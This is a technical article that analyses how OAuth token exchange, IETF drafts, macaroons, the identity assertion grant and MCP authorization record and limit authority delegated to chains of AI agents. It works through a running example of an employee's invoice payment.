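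The white paper's most useful suggestions are about limits. One is to restrict a credential by the number of operations instead of by time alone. A token that worked for only one payment would prevent the run of 300 payments described earlier, if the payments service kept count. The white paper also recommends that administrators or users set policies in advance, such as a budget, because per-request approval doesn't scale. Its example is an advertising agent that makes hundreds of changes within seconds of a single instruction.

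The white paper also describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which a signed Intent Mandate records the user's instruction and a signed Cart Mandate records the user's approval of a particular purchase. Maya's Intent Mandate could record that she wants to pay this supplier's invoice by Friday, and her Cart Mandate could contain the amount and the account. These mandates describe her errand far more closely than payments.create does. But if the user has authorized a task in advance, the agent can generate the Cart Mandate itself when the purchase precisely meets the Intent Mandate's conditions. Maya's protection then depends on how exact those conditions are and who checks them.

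The white paper also describes a case that none of the proposed tokens covers. A chief financial officer adds an agent to a group chat, where it answers questions using the officer's access to company data. Somebody asks about budgets, and the reply includes salaries that most people in the chat may not see. Even if the token names the officer and the agent correctly, and the request is within the officer's rights and the token's scope, the salaries leak because other people read the answer. To prevent this, the agent would need to use only the data that everyone in the chat may see, and according to the white paper, no standard method exists for determining which data that is.

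### Specified, recommended and built

The table below separates what each document specifies from what it only recommends or leaves optional. Even the specified parts are not binding, because none of the four documents is a standard.

| | South and colleagues | Senarath and Dissanayaka | Nagabhushanaradhya | South, white paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs the grant | The user, or in an appendix the login server | The login server | The login server | Left open |
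| Where the agent's name goes | The agent-ID token | The act claim | The sub claim, with the user in delegator_sub | The act or azp claim |
| Where the limit goes | The delegation token | The scope claim | The scope in each step of the chain, and a constraints claim | Policies, approved intents and operation counts |
| Specified | The purpose of each token, but not its format | The request parameters, the server's checks and a required act claim | The claim names, the subset rule and the service's checks | Nothing |
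| Recommended or optional | Limits on scope, and the steps from plain language to policy | The consent screen and the agent's name on it | The chain, the constraints and the list of capabilities | Everything |
| Implementation | None reported | WSO2's own product | None reported | Doesn't apply |

The WSO2 draft is the only one with a documented implementation. *Agent authentication*, a page in the manual for WSO2's login server, describes a flow that adopts the draft and sends requested_actor. WSO2 employees wrote the draft, so this shows that the company could build its own design, but not that another company's server would interpret the parameters the same way, which is the main thing a standard is meant to ensure.

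WSO2's *Token exchange for agents* describes a second route in the same product, an exchange that combines the user's token with the agent's. Both routes can produce a token with the user in `sub` and the agent in `act`. The payments service cannot determine from those two claims whether Maya saw the agent's name on a consent screen or the exchange took place without her. An auditor would have to look in the login server's records.

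WSO2's product also lets a company limit an agent's access by role, which the draft doesn't provide for. WSO2's slides, *Secure your AI with IAM for Agents*, use a hotel-booking assistant to show how a company registers agents and assigns them roles. A company using the product could therefore give payment-agent a narrower role than Maya's, but one that implemented only the draft would have to design that limit itself.

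South, Marro and colleagues (2025) presented the January paper at the ICML machine learning conference as *Position*, which argues that agents need authenticated delegation. Neither that work nor Nagabhushanaradhya's preprint reports a working system or a test.

Some of the missing tests would be easy to run. South and colleagues leave the reliability of translating plain language into policy for future work. A researcher could collect a few hundred instructions like Maya's, have a model translate them, plant errors in some of the policies, and count how many the users catch before approving. For the WSO2 draft, the researcher could ask people to approve a request on a screen that names actor-finance-v1, then ask them ten minutes later which agent they had authorized and what they had authorized it to do.

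## When one agent passes the task to another

Suppose Maya's company splits up the errand that payment-agent has so far handled alone. Payment-agent reads the invoice and passes the payment to treasury-agent, which chooses the company account to pay from. Treasury-agent then calls transfer-agent, the only program that sends requests to the payments service. Maya's authority passes along a delegation chain of three agents before the supplier gets its 480 euros. All three agents belong to her company and use the same login server.

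A chain of agents creates two new problems. The payments service may see only the last agent, and an agent in the middle may end up with more authority than the agent that called it.

### How nested act claims record the chain

With token exchange, each agent trades the token it receives for one that works at the next stop:

1. Payment-agent holds a token for calling treasury-agent. The token has Maya in sub and payment-agent in act.
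2. Treasury-agent receives that token along with the request. It sends the token to the login server as the subject_token, adds its own credential as the actor_token, and gets back a token for calling transfer-agent.
3. Transfer-agent does the same and gets a token for the payments service.

If the login server keeps the agents' names as it goes, the last token looks like this (without its times and serial number):

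```
{
  "iss":   "company-login",
  "sub":   "maya",
  "aud":   "company-payments",
  "scope": "payments.create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "transfer-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "treasury-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "payment-agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost act claim names the current actor, and each act claim nested inside it names the actor before. Jones and colleagues call the nested claims a "history trail" that connects the original request to the current actor.

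So exchanged tokens can record the chain, but the record is weak. Jones and colleagues write that nesting can express a chain, but they don't require a login server to preserve earlier actors, so a server that names only transfer-agent also complies. The login server writes the whole record, and the agents sign nothing. The record contains only names, with no place for any limit that payment-agent set for treasury-agent.

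### Earlier agents don't count

Suppose the company learns that planted text can mislead treasury-agent, and an administrator wants the payments service to refuse any payment that agent has handled. The token names treasury-agent, but under the rule described earlier, the service may base its decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor. Jones and colleagues call earlier actors "informational only".

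The payments service can still log the names, so the company can later list every payment that passed through treasury-agent. To stop new payments, the company has to make the login server refuse treasury-agent's exchanges, but that doesn't affect a token that transfer-agent already holds.

The rule also requires the payments service to make the same decision on two payments whose top-level claims match, even if one went straight from payment-agent to transfer-agent and the other passed through an agent that reads strangers' email. In return, the service needs a policy only for the agents that call it directly, so a company can add or replace agents further up the chain without changing that policy.

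### Narrowing authority at every hop

Attenuation is the rule that delegation may narrow authority but never widen it. Write A₀ for the set of permissions that Maya approved, and A₁, A₂ and A₃ for the sets in the tokens that the three agents obtain. The chain is attenuated if

```
A₃ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀
```

The sign ⊆ means "is contained in or equal to". If the condition holds at every hop, the last agent can't have a permission that Maya didn't approve.

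RFC 8693 has no such rule, and its rule for reporting scope doesn't help either. The server has to state the new token's scope only if it differs from the scope the client requested, regardless of the scope of the token the client handed in. So an agent that requests too much scope and gets it may receive a response that doesn't mention scope. Hardt's 2012 framework is stricter about refresh tokens, which can't give a client any scope the user didn't originally grant.

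Here is how a chain can go wrong. Maya's rights at the payments service are

```
r   read invoices
c   create payments
a   approve colleagues' payments
b   edit suppliers' bank details
```

and she approved r and c for the assistant application. Treasury-agent also approves payments for other managers, so the login server lists a among the permissions it may hold. Treasury-agent's programmers have it request c and a in every exchange. The login server checks that Maya has both rights and that treasury-agent may hold both, and it grants the request without looking at the scope of the incoming token.

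| Token obtained by | Permissions | Within the previous token? | Within what Maya approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant application | A₀ = {r, c} | | Yes |
| payment-agent | A₁ = {r, c} | Yes | Yes |
| treasury-agent | A₂ = {c, a} | **No** | **No** |
| transfer-agent | A₃ = {c, a} | Yes | **No** |

Transfer-agent can now approve a colleague's payment in Maya's name. The payments service won't catch this by checking Maya's own rights, because she is allowed to approve payments. Comparing the last two tokens won't catch it either, because the third hop passed on the same permission that the second had wrongly gained.

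The login server could prevent the error by comparing each request with the incoming token, which would stop treasury-agent's exchange. Alternatively, the payments service could allow only what every set in the chain allows:

```
A₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ A₃ = {c}
```

The wrongly added permission disappears without anyone having to find the hop that added it. But the service would need all four permission sets, and an exchanged token contains only the last one.

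Amounts work the same way. A permission to create payments of up to 480 euros is the set of all payments of 480 euros or less, so a limit of 300 is narrower and a limit of 500 is wider.

Attenuation limits each token but not the total. Suppose payment-agent may make one payment of up to 480 euros and passes that permission to two agents. Neither can spend more than payment-agent could, but together they can spend 960 euros. To prevent this, the payments service or the login server has to keep a shared count of what the agents have spent. *DAAP* (Kumar, 2026) proposes attenuated delegation through token exchange but explicitly leaves "budget ledgers" to other specifications.

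### When Maya changes her mind

Maya withdraws her consent at 9:06, one minute after payment-agent got its token. The tokens in this example last five minutes each, apart from Maya's original one:

| Token obtained by | Issued | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant application | 9:00 | 10:00 |
| payment-agent | 9:05 | 9:10 |
| treasury-agent | 9:09 | 9:14 |
| transfer-agent | 9:13 | 9:18 |

When Maya withdraws consent at 9:06, the last two tokens don't exist yet, but the login server can still issue them. At 9:09 it receives payment-agent's token, finds it genuine and unexpired, and exchanges it. The same happens at 9:13, so transfer-agent can create payments until 9:18, twelve minutes after she withdrew consent.

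This follows from the point made earlier, that an exchange "does not create a tight linkage between the input and output tokens". Jones and colleagues say that passing revocations along may be desirable but is not part of the protocol. They also let a server issue a refresh token from an exchange, for a client that needs access after the original credential stops working. A refresh token in the middle of Maya's chain could keep it working for days.

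A login server can do better with two rules of its own. It can refuse to issue a token that outlives the one it came from. Every token in the chain would then expire by 9:10, so the agents would have five minutes for the whole task and the 9:13 exchange would fail. The server can also record which consent each token came from and refuse further exchanges once the user withdraws that consent.

Neither rule affects a token that the payments service already holds. For such a token, the login server has to notify the service, or the service has to ask the login server. DeCock recommends watching the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), a specification for sending such notices in real time, for example when a session ends or a credential changes. A companion document that narrows the choices left to implementers was in public review until 25 September. The payments service would still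 need to know which of its tokens derive from Maya's consent, and the nested act claim doesn't include that information.

### Writing the limits into the chain

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, start from the weaknesses of act. In their words, it records "only the identity of each actor in the chain, not the authorization constraints". Their Internet-Draft from June, by employees of Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, adds a claim called delegation_chain. It sits beside act and contains one signed record for each time an agent passes authority to another. For Maya's payment it could look like this:

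```
"delegation_chain": [
  {
    "delegator_id":         "treasury-agent",
    "delegatee_id":         "transfer-agent",
    "delegation_timestamp": 1791364380,
    "scope":                "payments.create",
    "operation_summary":    "Pay invoice 2291",
    "delegator_signature":  "(treasury-agent's signature)",
    "as_signature":         "(the login server's signature)"
  },
  {
    "delegator_id":         "payment-agent",
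    "delegatee_id":         "treasury-agent",
    "delegation_timestamp": 1791364140,
    "scope":                "invoices.read payments.create",
    "operation_summary":    "Pay invoice 2291",
    "delegator_signature":  "(payment-agent's signature)",
    "as_signature":         "(the login server's signature)"
  }
]
```

(Real identifiers would be web-style addresses from which a service can find the agent's public key.)

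In this design the delegating agent makes the request, whereas in Jones and colleagues' example the receiving service does. Payment-agent names treasury-agent and the scope it should get. The login server must check that this scope fits inside payment-agent's own, so a request for {c, a} would fail. The server must also confirm that payment-agent's token permits delegation, so an agent can have permission to pay without permission to delegate that authority.

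The agent's signature, which is recommended but optional, protects against a dishonest or compromised login server. Without treasury-agent's private key, the server can't forge a record in which treasury-agent hands over its authority.

The simplest version of Liu and colleagues' design leaves open the gap they set out to close. The scope field is optional, as is delegated_policy, a field for more detailed rules. A minimal record contains the two agents' names, a time, a summary and the login server's signature. The scope then appears only in the token, which shows the limits of the last hop. Liu and colleagues still require the payments service to check that scope never widened along the chain, but the service never receives the earlier tokens, so it would have to trust the login server, as it does today. A company that adopts this design should make the scope field mandatory.

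Detailed policies can also be hard for a program to compare. Liu and colleagues require each policy to be at least as restrictive as the one before it, but their own two-hop example appears to break this rule. Agent A lets agent B perform only an action called cart_op. Agent B then lets agent C perform inventory_check on item 123. Read literally, the second policy allows something the first forbids. Perhaps a checkout system would count an inventory check as part of a cart operation, but a program couldn't determine that by comparing the two policies.

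Liu and colleagues acknowledge that comparing policies can be computationally intractable when the policy language is expressive, and they let the receiving service rely on the login server's signature instead. An easier test is whether every policy in the chain allows the current request, since software can usually evaluate a policy against one request quickly. The service can do this without working out whether one policy is narrower than another. In the example above, agent C's inventory check would fail because agent A's policy doesn't allow it, which would at least expose the mistake.

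The design also lets the login server pause an exchange and send Maya to an approval page that shows the new agent, its scope and a summary of the task. Liu and colleagues recommend this when an agent joins for the first time, and for risky operations such as financial transactions even if the user has approved the agent before. If the server followed that advice at both hops, Maya would get two prompts for one 480-euro invoice. The server may skip them if she has given a standing approval that covers this kind of delegation, in which case her control depends on how broad that approval is.

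Liu and colleagues estimate that each record adds 500 to 1,000 bytes to the token. Maya's two records would add one to two kilobytes, and five records would add up to five kilobytes. Many web proxies accept at most eight kilobytes of headers by default. Liu and colleagues suggest limiting the chain to five hops or replacing it with a reference that the service looks up.

Their rules for revocation are much firmer than those in RFC 8693. If Maya withdraws the original grant, every token that came from it must count as invalid. If payment-agent withdraws its delegation to treasury-agent, treasury-agent's and transfer-agent's tokens become invalid, but payment-agent's own token remains valid.

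Enforcement is less strict. A service must use at least one of three methods to detect revocation: short-lived tokens, a query to the login server about each token in the chain, or notices sent by the login server. If a company relies on short-lived tokens alone, a revoked token keeps working until it expires, and the recommended lifetime is 5 to 15 minutes. Querying each token is difficult because the records identify agents, not tokens, so the payments service can't easily ask about Maya's original token, which it has never seen.

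### Proving which agents took part

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that RFC 8693 permits nested act claims, which hold the list of names, but doesn't define how servers should build, extend, disclose or check them. Two companies could each follow the standard and produce chains that the other can't interpret.

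Their draft, also from June, offers six profiles, meaning fixed sets of rules. A company picks one when a workflow starts and can't change it partway through. Part of the choice is how much of the chain the next recipient sees:

| Disclosure | What the payments service sees in Maya's chain |
|---|---|
| Full | payment-agent, treasury-agent and transfer-agent, in order |
| Subset | Whichever of them the login server selects, or none |
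| Actor only | transfer-agent |

The other part is the kind of evidence. In the declared profiles, the login server vouches for the chain. In the verified ones, each agent also signs a proof of its own step, and the token carries a running cryptographic commitment that ties each step to those before it. An investigator could then show that treasury-agent took part without relying only on the login server's assertion.

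An agent joins the chain only when it acts toward the next recipient, not when it receives a token. For example, treasury-agent would be missing from the record if it received Maya's request and did nothing with it.

Full disclosure helps auditors but reveals to every recipient how a company's systems fit together. Prasad and colleagues give a bank's wire-payment pipeline as a case that suits actor-only disclosure. Maya's company might agree and keep the full history at its login server. But if it wants the payments service to refuse anything that passed through treasury-agent, it needs a profile that discloses treasury-agent.

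Such a refusal would contradict the rule that earlier actors are informational only. Prasad and colleagues deal with this by adding a claim called actp, which names the profile. If a token includes this claim, the disclosed chain becomes authoritative, and a service may base decisions on which agents took part and in what order. Otherwise, the old rule applies. A service that doesn't recognize the new claim would apply the old rule even to a token that includes it, and let the payment through.

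None of this limits what an agent may do. Prasad and colleagues say their draft doesn't define business authorization policy, and they don't require every token to include a scope. In the earlier example, a fully verified chain could show that Maya's authority went from payment-agent to treasury-agent to transfer-agent, and the last token could still include the wrongly added right to approve payments.

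One of the draft's new claims, acti, could help with revocation, though. It identifies the workflow and stays the same in every token from the first hop to the last. If the login server told the payments service to reject the acti for Maya's errand, every token from that errand would stop working at once. The service would have to store the identifier only until the last of those tokens expired.

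### Tokens that an agent can narrow by itself

In all the designs described so far, an agent has to ask the login server for each narrower token. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) proposed a credential whose holder can add restrictions without contacting anyone, and later holders cannot remove them.

A macaroon relies on a function called HMAC, which takes a key and a message and produces a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody can work back from the code to the key. Suppose the payments service has a secret key K and issues a macaroon for Maya's errand:

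```
s₀ = HMAC(K,  "token 81: create payments")
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "amount at most 480 euros")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "only to the supplier's account")
s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "before 9:15")
```

1. Payment-agent receives the text "token 81: create payments" and the code s₀.
2. It adds the 480-euro condition, uses s₀ as the key to compute s₁, and gives treasury-agent both lines of text with s₁. It keeps s₀ to itself.
3. Treasury-agent adds the supplier's account and passes on three lines with s₂. Transfer-agent adds the time limit.
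4. The payments service receives the four lines of text and s₃. Starting from K, it recomputes all the codes. If the last one matches, it checks that the payment satisfies every condition.

Treasury-agent can't drop the 480-euro condition, because it would need s₀ to compute a valid code without that condition. Adding a condition of "amount at most 9,000 euros" has no effect, since a payment must satisfy both. The authority that reaches the service is always the intersection of what every hop allowed, so treasury-agent can't gain the right to approve payments as it did in the faulty exchange in the table above.

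Nested act claims record which parties took part but not the limits each party set. A basic macaroon does record every limit, but it doesn't show who added each one, because anyone holding the macaroon can add another.

Two 2026 proposals for AI agents also use credentials that the holder can narrow without asking a server. One is a March paper on an Agent Identity Protocol, and the other is Google DeepMind's delegation capability tokens. (The initials AIP are not a reliable guide to the first of these. George Fletcher told the OAuth working group in June that many different authors were competing for the name, according to the IETF's minutes.)

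### Offline narrowing or central control

A macaroon can be narrowed offline, without the exchange that Maya's chain needs at each hop, so narrowing is faster and keeps working if the login server is down. Offline narrowing also makes it easy to set precise limits. Payment-agent can add "invoice 2291 only" even if no one has defined a scope for it, provided the payments service understands the condition.

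When treasury-agent requests an exchange, the login server can refuse because the company has suspended that agent, or ask Maya first. With a macaroon, the login server receives no notice that treasury-agent is involved, so the company loses the chance to refuse.

This control is weaker if the tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Payment-agent could skip the exchange and hand its own payments token to another agent, and the payments service would treat the caller as payment-agent. Liu and colleagues address this by requiring the service to check that the party presenting a token is the latest agent in the chain, and they recommend tying each token to a key that only that agent holds. A company that wants central control needs those measures as well as the exchange. Macaroons in their basic form have the same weakness.

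Macaroons make it easier to revoke a whole chain, while token exchange makes it easier to revoke one branch. Every macaroon in Maya's chain begins with "token 81", so the payments service can block that number and disable all of them, including copies it has never seen. With plain token exchange, the company would have to find each descendant token or wait for it to expire. Cutting off only treasury-agent and the agents after it is harder with macaroons, because the service needs some condition that marks that branch. With token exchange, the login server can refuse treasury-agent by name.

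Birgisson and colleagues also allow conditions that another service has to confirm. The company could require its login server to confirm that Maya still works there, with each confirmation valid for a few minutes. This restores some central control and adds one request, not one per hop.

Central exchange seems the better choice for a chain that ends in a payment. A few extra requests matter little for a 480-euro transfer, and the company will want to know which agents handled it. Offline narrowing suits an agent that splits 300 documents among 30 helpers, each needing to read ten documents for two minutes. A company could also use both, with the login server issuing a short-lived token that the agents narrow among themselves.

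### What the working group has adopted

The OAuth working group has not adopted the draft by Liu and colleagues or the one by Prasad and colleagues. The file names of adopted drafts normally begin with draft-ietf, but these two begin with draft-liu and draft-mw.

When Fletcher presented his 32 drafts at the June meeting, he raised the idea of combining the seven on delegation into one, but wondered whether it was too early. He suspected some of the drafts weren't ready for any attention. One he had agreed to review after the March meeting "didn't end up saying anything". He also asked how many of the drafts had been deployed and how many were AI-generated.

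As a test, Dick Hardt suggested that authors define the problem and explain why nothing else can solve it. Bjorn Hjelm complained that people were using different names for the same thing and proposing solutions before agreeing on the problem. Paul Carleton described how the MCP project, which also receives many proposals, publishes its priorities and requires each proposal to have a sponsor among its maintainers. The IETF has no equivalent gatekeeper, and the chair, Rifaat Shekh-Yusef, asked instead for discussion of specific documents on the mailing list. Fletcher still worried that a broader charter wouldn't help if "the same three people" did all the work.

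New drafts kept appearing. DeCock reported in August that, by one count, more than 70 individual drafts were before the OAuth group, though that figure isn't limited to agents. The IETF (2026) lists the slides for the group's two July sessions in Vienna, including one deck on clustering the group's work and another on gaps in agent authorization. None of the listed decks has the title of either chain draft.

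| Document | What it contributes to a chain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange, by Jones and colleagues | Nested names of earlier actors | Published standard since 2020 |
| Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains | Carries a user's identity and authorization from one login server to another | Adopted by the OAuth group and approved by the IETF's steering group |
| Transaction Tokens | Record a request's context inside one organization | Adopted by the OAuth group |
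| delegation_chain, by Liu and colleagues | Signed records that can include each hop's limits | Individual draft, expires 8 December 2026 |
| Actor chains, by Prasad and colleagues | Rules and proofs for the list of names | Individual draft, expires 17 December 2026 |
| DAAP, by Kumar | Attenuated delegation through token exchange | Individual draft, expires 3 March 2027 |

The second row is the furthest along of the new work, but it doesn't settle the question of limits. According to the text Liu and colleagues quote, it leaves open how a login server should represent the claims it carries over. They propose delegation_chain to fill that gap.

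Other individual drafts try to combine the pieces. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, promises "real-time cascading revocation" without defining a new kind of token. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026), written by the same four people as the delegation_chain draft and a fifth, combines delegation over several hops with policies and evidence of the user's consent.

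Attenuation was still under discussion in November. The IETF (2026) archive of the OAuth mailing list shows an invitation to a side meeting called "Attenuating Authorization Tokens" at that month's San Francisco meeting, and new drafts on "delegation receipts" and "proof of intent". Hardt also wrote to the list about an OpenID Foundation working group for AAuth, his newer protocol.

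## When an employer's identity system grants the access

Maya's three agents all used her company's login server, but many services people use at work belong to other companies. Suppose her employer keeps old invoices in an outside archive, which has its own login server but lets employees sign in with their company accounts (single sign-on). Payment-agent needs to compare the 480-euro invoice with last month's. Under ordinary OAuth, the assistant would send Maya to the archive's login server to approve the access. Her employer's login server would not be involved, so the company might never learn that she had connected the two applications.

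Under a newer grant, the employer makes that decision and Maya no longer sees a consent screen. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes it as a way for the company's identity provider, the login server that its applications already trust, to broker access between those applications. Vendors call the pattern Cross App Access.

### A token without a consent screen

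In Maya's case, the grant works like this:

1. Maya signs in to the assistant application through the company's login server. The assistant receives an ID token, the signed statement of who she is.
2. The assistant sends the company's login server a token exchange request with the ID token as the subject_token. It names the archive's login server as the audience and asks for the scope invoices.read.
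3. The login server checks that it issued the ID token to this same client. It then applies a policy that an administrator wrote in advance, which determines whether the assistant may act for Maya at the archive, and with which scopes. It can grant fewer scopes than the assistant requested or require Maya to sign in again more securely.
4. If the policy allows the request, the login server returns a signed assertion, which lasts five minutes in the draft's example.
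5. The assistant presents the assertion to the archive's login server and authenticates with the credentials it holds there. The archive's server checks that the assertion is addressed to it and names this client, matches "maya" to one of its own accounts, applies its own policy and issues an access token.
6. The assistant uses the access token to read the invoices.

Decoded, the assertion in step 4 might look like this:

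```
{
  "iss":       "company-login",
  "sub":       "maya",
  "aud":       "archive-login",
  "client_id": "invoice-assistant",
  "resource":  "invoice-archive",
  "scope":     "invoices.read",
  "iat":       1791363900,
  "exp":       1791364200,
  "jti":       "c05b77e1"
}
```

The archive's login server normally shouldn't issue a refresh token, because the assistant could use it to get new access tokens even after its assertion has expired, without another check against the company's policy. When the access token runs out, the assistant has to present a valid assertion again. If the old assertion has expired, the assistant has to request a new one, and the company's policy applies to that request.

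Removing an assistant's access may not take effect immediately, though. In the draft's example, the access token lasts 24 hours. If an administrator removes the assistant from the policy at 9:30 on Wednesday, the company's login server stops issuing assertions for it, but a token that the archive issued at 9:06 could work until Thursday morning.

The grant is only for reaching another organization's systems. Parecki and colleagues forbid a login server from exchanging its own assertion for an access token within the same domain, because this could accidentally broaden the authorization. The assistant still needs ordinary token exchange to reach the company's own payments service.

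### Maya's authority or the employer's?

The access token lets the assistant use Maya's account at the archive, with her rights. Her employer, rather than Maya, decided to allow this. The draft lists as a precondition that the enterprise has granted the client permission to act on behalf of its users.

Letting the employer grant access is easy to defend at work. Maya has an archive account only because her employer pays for it, the invoices belong to the company, and the company could have let the assistant read them without involving her. Employees are also poor at screening access requests when there are many of them. A post on DEV Community gives the hypothetical example of a company with 500 employees and eight connected tools, which would need 4,000 separate consents, and of someone in finance who links a personal account to a company tool by mistake.

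The defence is weaker when the user isn't an employee. Parecki and colleagues made their text less specific to enterprises in the previous version, and one of their use cases is a business that signs in its own customers. Its application calls outside services, such as fraud detection or document processing, on behalf of the signed-in customer without a separate prompt. The data may well belong to the customer, and the business that decides to share it isn't the customer's employer.

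Another use case lets an email program use the grant without registering with the calendar service's login server. This seems to conflict with the draft's security advice, which recommends the grant only for clients that can keep a secret and recommends that others send the user to a normal consent screen.

The token also doesn't show who made the decision. The assertion can include when Maya signed in and whether she used a second factor. An auditor could mistake these details for evidence that she approved the access, but they show only that she signed in to the assistant. If the login server accepts refresh tokens in step 2, the assistant can get new assertions long after she has gone home.

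The employer's policy can still limit the agent more tightly than Maya would. An administrator could allow invoices.read for everyone and refuse all other scopes. The assertion can also carry authorization_details, so the policy could name particular documents. But scope is optional in the assertion, so if the assistant doesn't request one and the login server doesn't add one, the archive's server has to decide what access to grant.

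### What the assertion says about the agent

The assertion above doesn't mention payment-agent. It names Maya in sub and the assistant application in client_id.

Parecki and colleagues allow an act claim but don't require one. The assistant may also send an actor_token in step 2, but the draft doesn't specify how the login server should check it or whether it should lead to an act claim. An earlier version discouraged clients from sending an actor_token. The draft leaves the rules to future extensions, which have to deal with the risk that a client could combine Maya's valid ID token with the credential of an unrelated or less trusted agent and get an assertion that overstates what that agent may do.

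The draft's AI example avoids the problem by making the agent the OAuth client. An employee, John Connor, signs in to an agent. The agent tries to call an outside tool, identifies the login server that protects it, and obtains an assertion with the scopes agent.read and agent.write. If that server doesn't support the grant, the agent can send Connor through an ordinary consent flow. The agent's web address appears in client_id, and there is no act claim. A service that recognizes this address as an agent's can identify the agent, but Parecki and colleagues warn elsewhere that the client's identity is "not a substitute for actor identity".

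The final token may contain even less. The archive's login server chooses the token's format, and the draft's example is a string of random characters. The rules for step 5 cover the audience, client, user and scopes, but include no instruction to copy an act claim into the access token. Even if Maya's company named payment-agent in every assertion, the archive's records might show only Maya and the assistant.

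### The Model Context Protocol

MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools, now includes this grant. The protocol's ordinary authorization rules use OAuth. Under the November 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), these rules let a client make requests to a restricted server "on behalf of resource owners", but supporting them is optional. Servers reached over the web should follow the rules if they support authorization, while those that run as local programs should get their credentials from their environment instead.

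In the standard arrangement, each user authorizes each client for each server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation calls this ideal for consumer applications and offers companies an extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, in which the IT or security team sets the policy through the identity provider. The extension uses the identity assertion grant, so Maya's assistant would get its token for an MCP server through the six steps above, with that server in place of the archive.

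The proposal behind the extension has Final status, and its stated benefit for administrators is control over which MCP servers people can use. This control is coarse because one server can offer dozens of tools. If an administrator approves a payments server for Maya's department, the scopes still have to determine whether the agent may only read invoices or also create payments.

Scopes can also grow during a session. According to Descope, a company that sells login software, the 2026 revision of the protocol changes how a client responds when a server demands a scope it lacks. The client now requests the new scope together with all those it already has. Payment-agent might start with invoices.read, meet a demand for payments.create and end up with a token for both. This keeps Maya's agent from losing access halfway through a task, but it conflicts with the advice to give each token the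 minimum scope for the task at hand. A forged invoice that the agent reads after the upgrade can do more damage because the token now also covers payments.

Once the assistant has a token for an MCP server, that server usually has to call another service. For example, a server with a tool called pay_invoice has to call the payments service. The protocol forbids the server from simply forwarding the token it received, a shortcut developers call token passthrough. Maya's token is addressed to the MCP server, so the payments service should reject it. If the payments service accepted it anyway, any tool server that had received one of Maya's tokens could use it to make payments.

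The rules don't specify what the server should do instead. *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) complained in November that the June 2025 version of the protocol had no standard mechanism for the onward call, so even official implementations couldn't follow its best practices. Six months later, tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) reported that a request for explicit support for on-behalf-of token exchange was still open (the project's issue 214) and that companies were improvising in the meantime. Both sources are personal blogs, but they agree on the rule and on what is missing from it.

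A developer who has to improvise has roughly three options:

| The MCP server's onward token | What the payments service sees |
|---|---|
| An exchanged token with an act claim | Maya, with the MCP server as the current actor and perhaps payment-agent nested inside |
| An exchanged token without an act claim | Maya |
| The server's own service account | The MCP server, and not Maya |

All three comply with the ban on passthrough. The last is probably the quickest to build, but it recreates the confused deputy problem, because anyone who can call the tool can use the server's rights.

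### Between organizations, and inside one

The identity assertion grant is a special case of identity chaining. In identity chaining, a client exchanges a token at its own login server for a signed grant addressed to another organization's login server, then exchanges that grant there for an access token. If the second organization needs to call a third, its software repeats the process. Parecki and colleagues say that identity chaining intentionally leaves many details open, and they specify those details for the case where both sides already use the same identity provider for sign-in.

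Transaction tokens do a related job inside one organization. When the assistant asks the archive for an invoice, the request may pass from a web gateway to a search service and then to a storage service. Without further measures, the storage service can identify only the search service as the caller. A transaction token travels with the request and carries the identities of the user and the software involved, along with the context of the authorization. It isn't meant to leave the organization, so if the archive has to call an outside company, it needs something like identity chaining again.

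Neither mechanism was designed specifically for AI agents, and an Amazon engineer has been trying to add them to the second. Raut (2025), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, defined two new fields in November, called actor and principal. The actor field named the agent, and the principal field named the person or system that had set the agent going. Raut still used both fields in a version from early April 2026, but about a week later the next version replaced them. Simplified, the change looks like this:

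```
EARLY APRIL 2026                 A WEEK LATER

"actor":     "payment-agent"     "act": { "sub": "payment-agent" }
"principal": "maya"              "sub": "maya"
```

Both versions identify the same two parties, but the second uses claim names that other OAuth documents already define. The base specification for transaction tokens has its own sub claim, so the older design had two places to name the person behind a request, and a service would have needed a rule for when the two differed. A service that already reads the act claim from token exchange can also find the agent without new code.

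Raut says the claims help trace an agent's actions "deep down the web service graph". The latest version, dated October and hosted by the IETF (2026) under the same title, adds that a security team could reconstruct after an incident which services and data stores an agent reached. These benefits help with tracing but don't limit the agent. The latest version defines no new token types or grant types.

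### One form for the actor

By now the agent's name might have to survive three changes of format: in the assertion that crosses to the archive, in the access token that the archive issues, and in the transaction token that travels among the archive's services. Separate documents specify the three. McGuinness, whose actor profile from April has come up several times already, gives them a common form for the act claim. In Maya's assertion it might be:

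```
"sub": "maya",
"act": {
  "iss":         "company-login",
  "sub":         "payment-agent",
  "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
}
```

In token exchange, `iss` is optional inside `act`. McGuinness makes it mandatory because two companies may each have an agent named `payment-agent`. The `iss` inside `act` doesn't have to match the issuer of the token, so the archive's own login server could issue the next token and still put `company-login` in that field. A service must treat two names as different agents, even if they look alike, unless it has a configured rule that they refer to the same one.

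The sub_profile claim is only recommended. If it is missing, a service that has rules for different kinds of actor must treat the actor as unclassified and should apply its stricter policy. An issuer therefore can't get looser treatment for an agent by leaving out the claim.

The profile also lets servers publish in their OAuth metadata that they support it. At present the company would have to ask the archive, and every other outside service, whether it supports act claims. With the new parameters, the company's software could look this up. Published support would mean that the archive handles the claim in the agreed way, but not that it applies lower limits to agents, since McGuinness leaves that to each service. He recommends checking the user and the current actor as a pair for sensitive requests but doesn't require every service to do so on every request.

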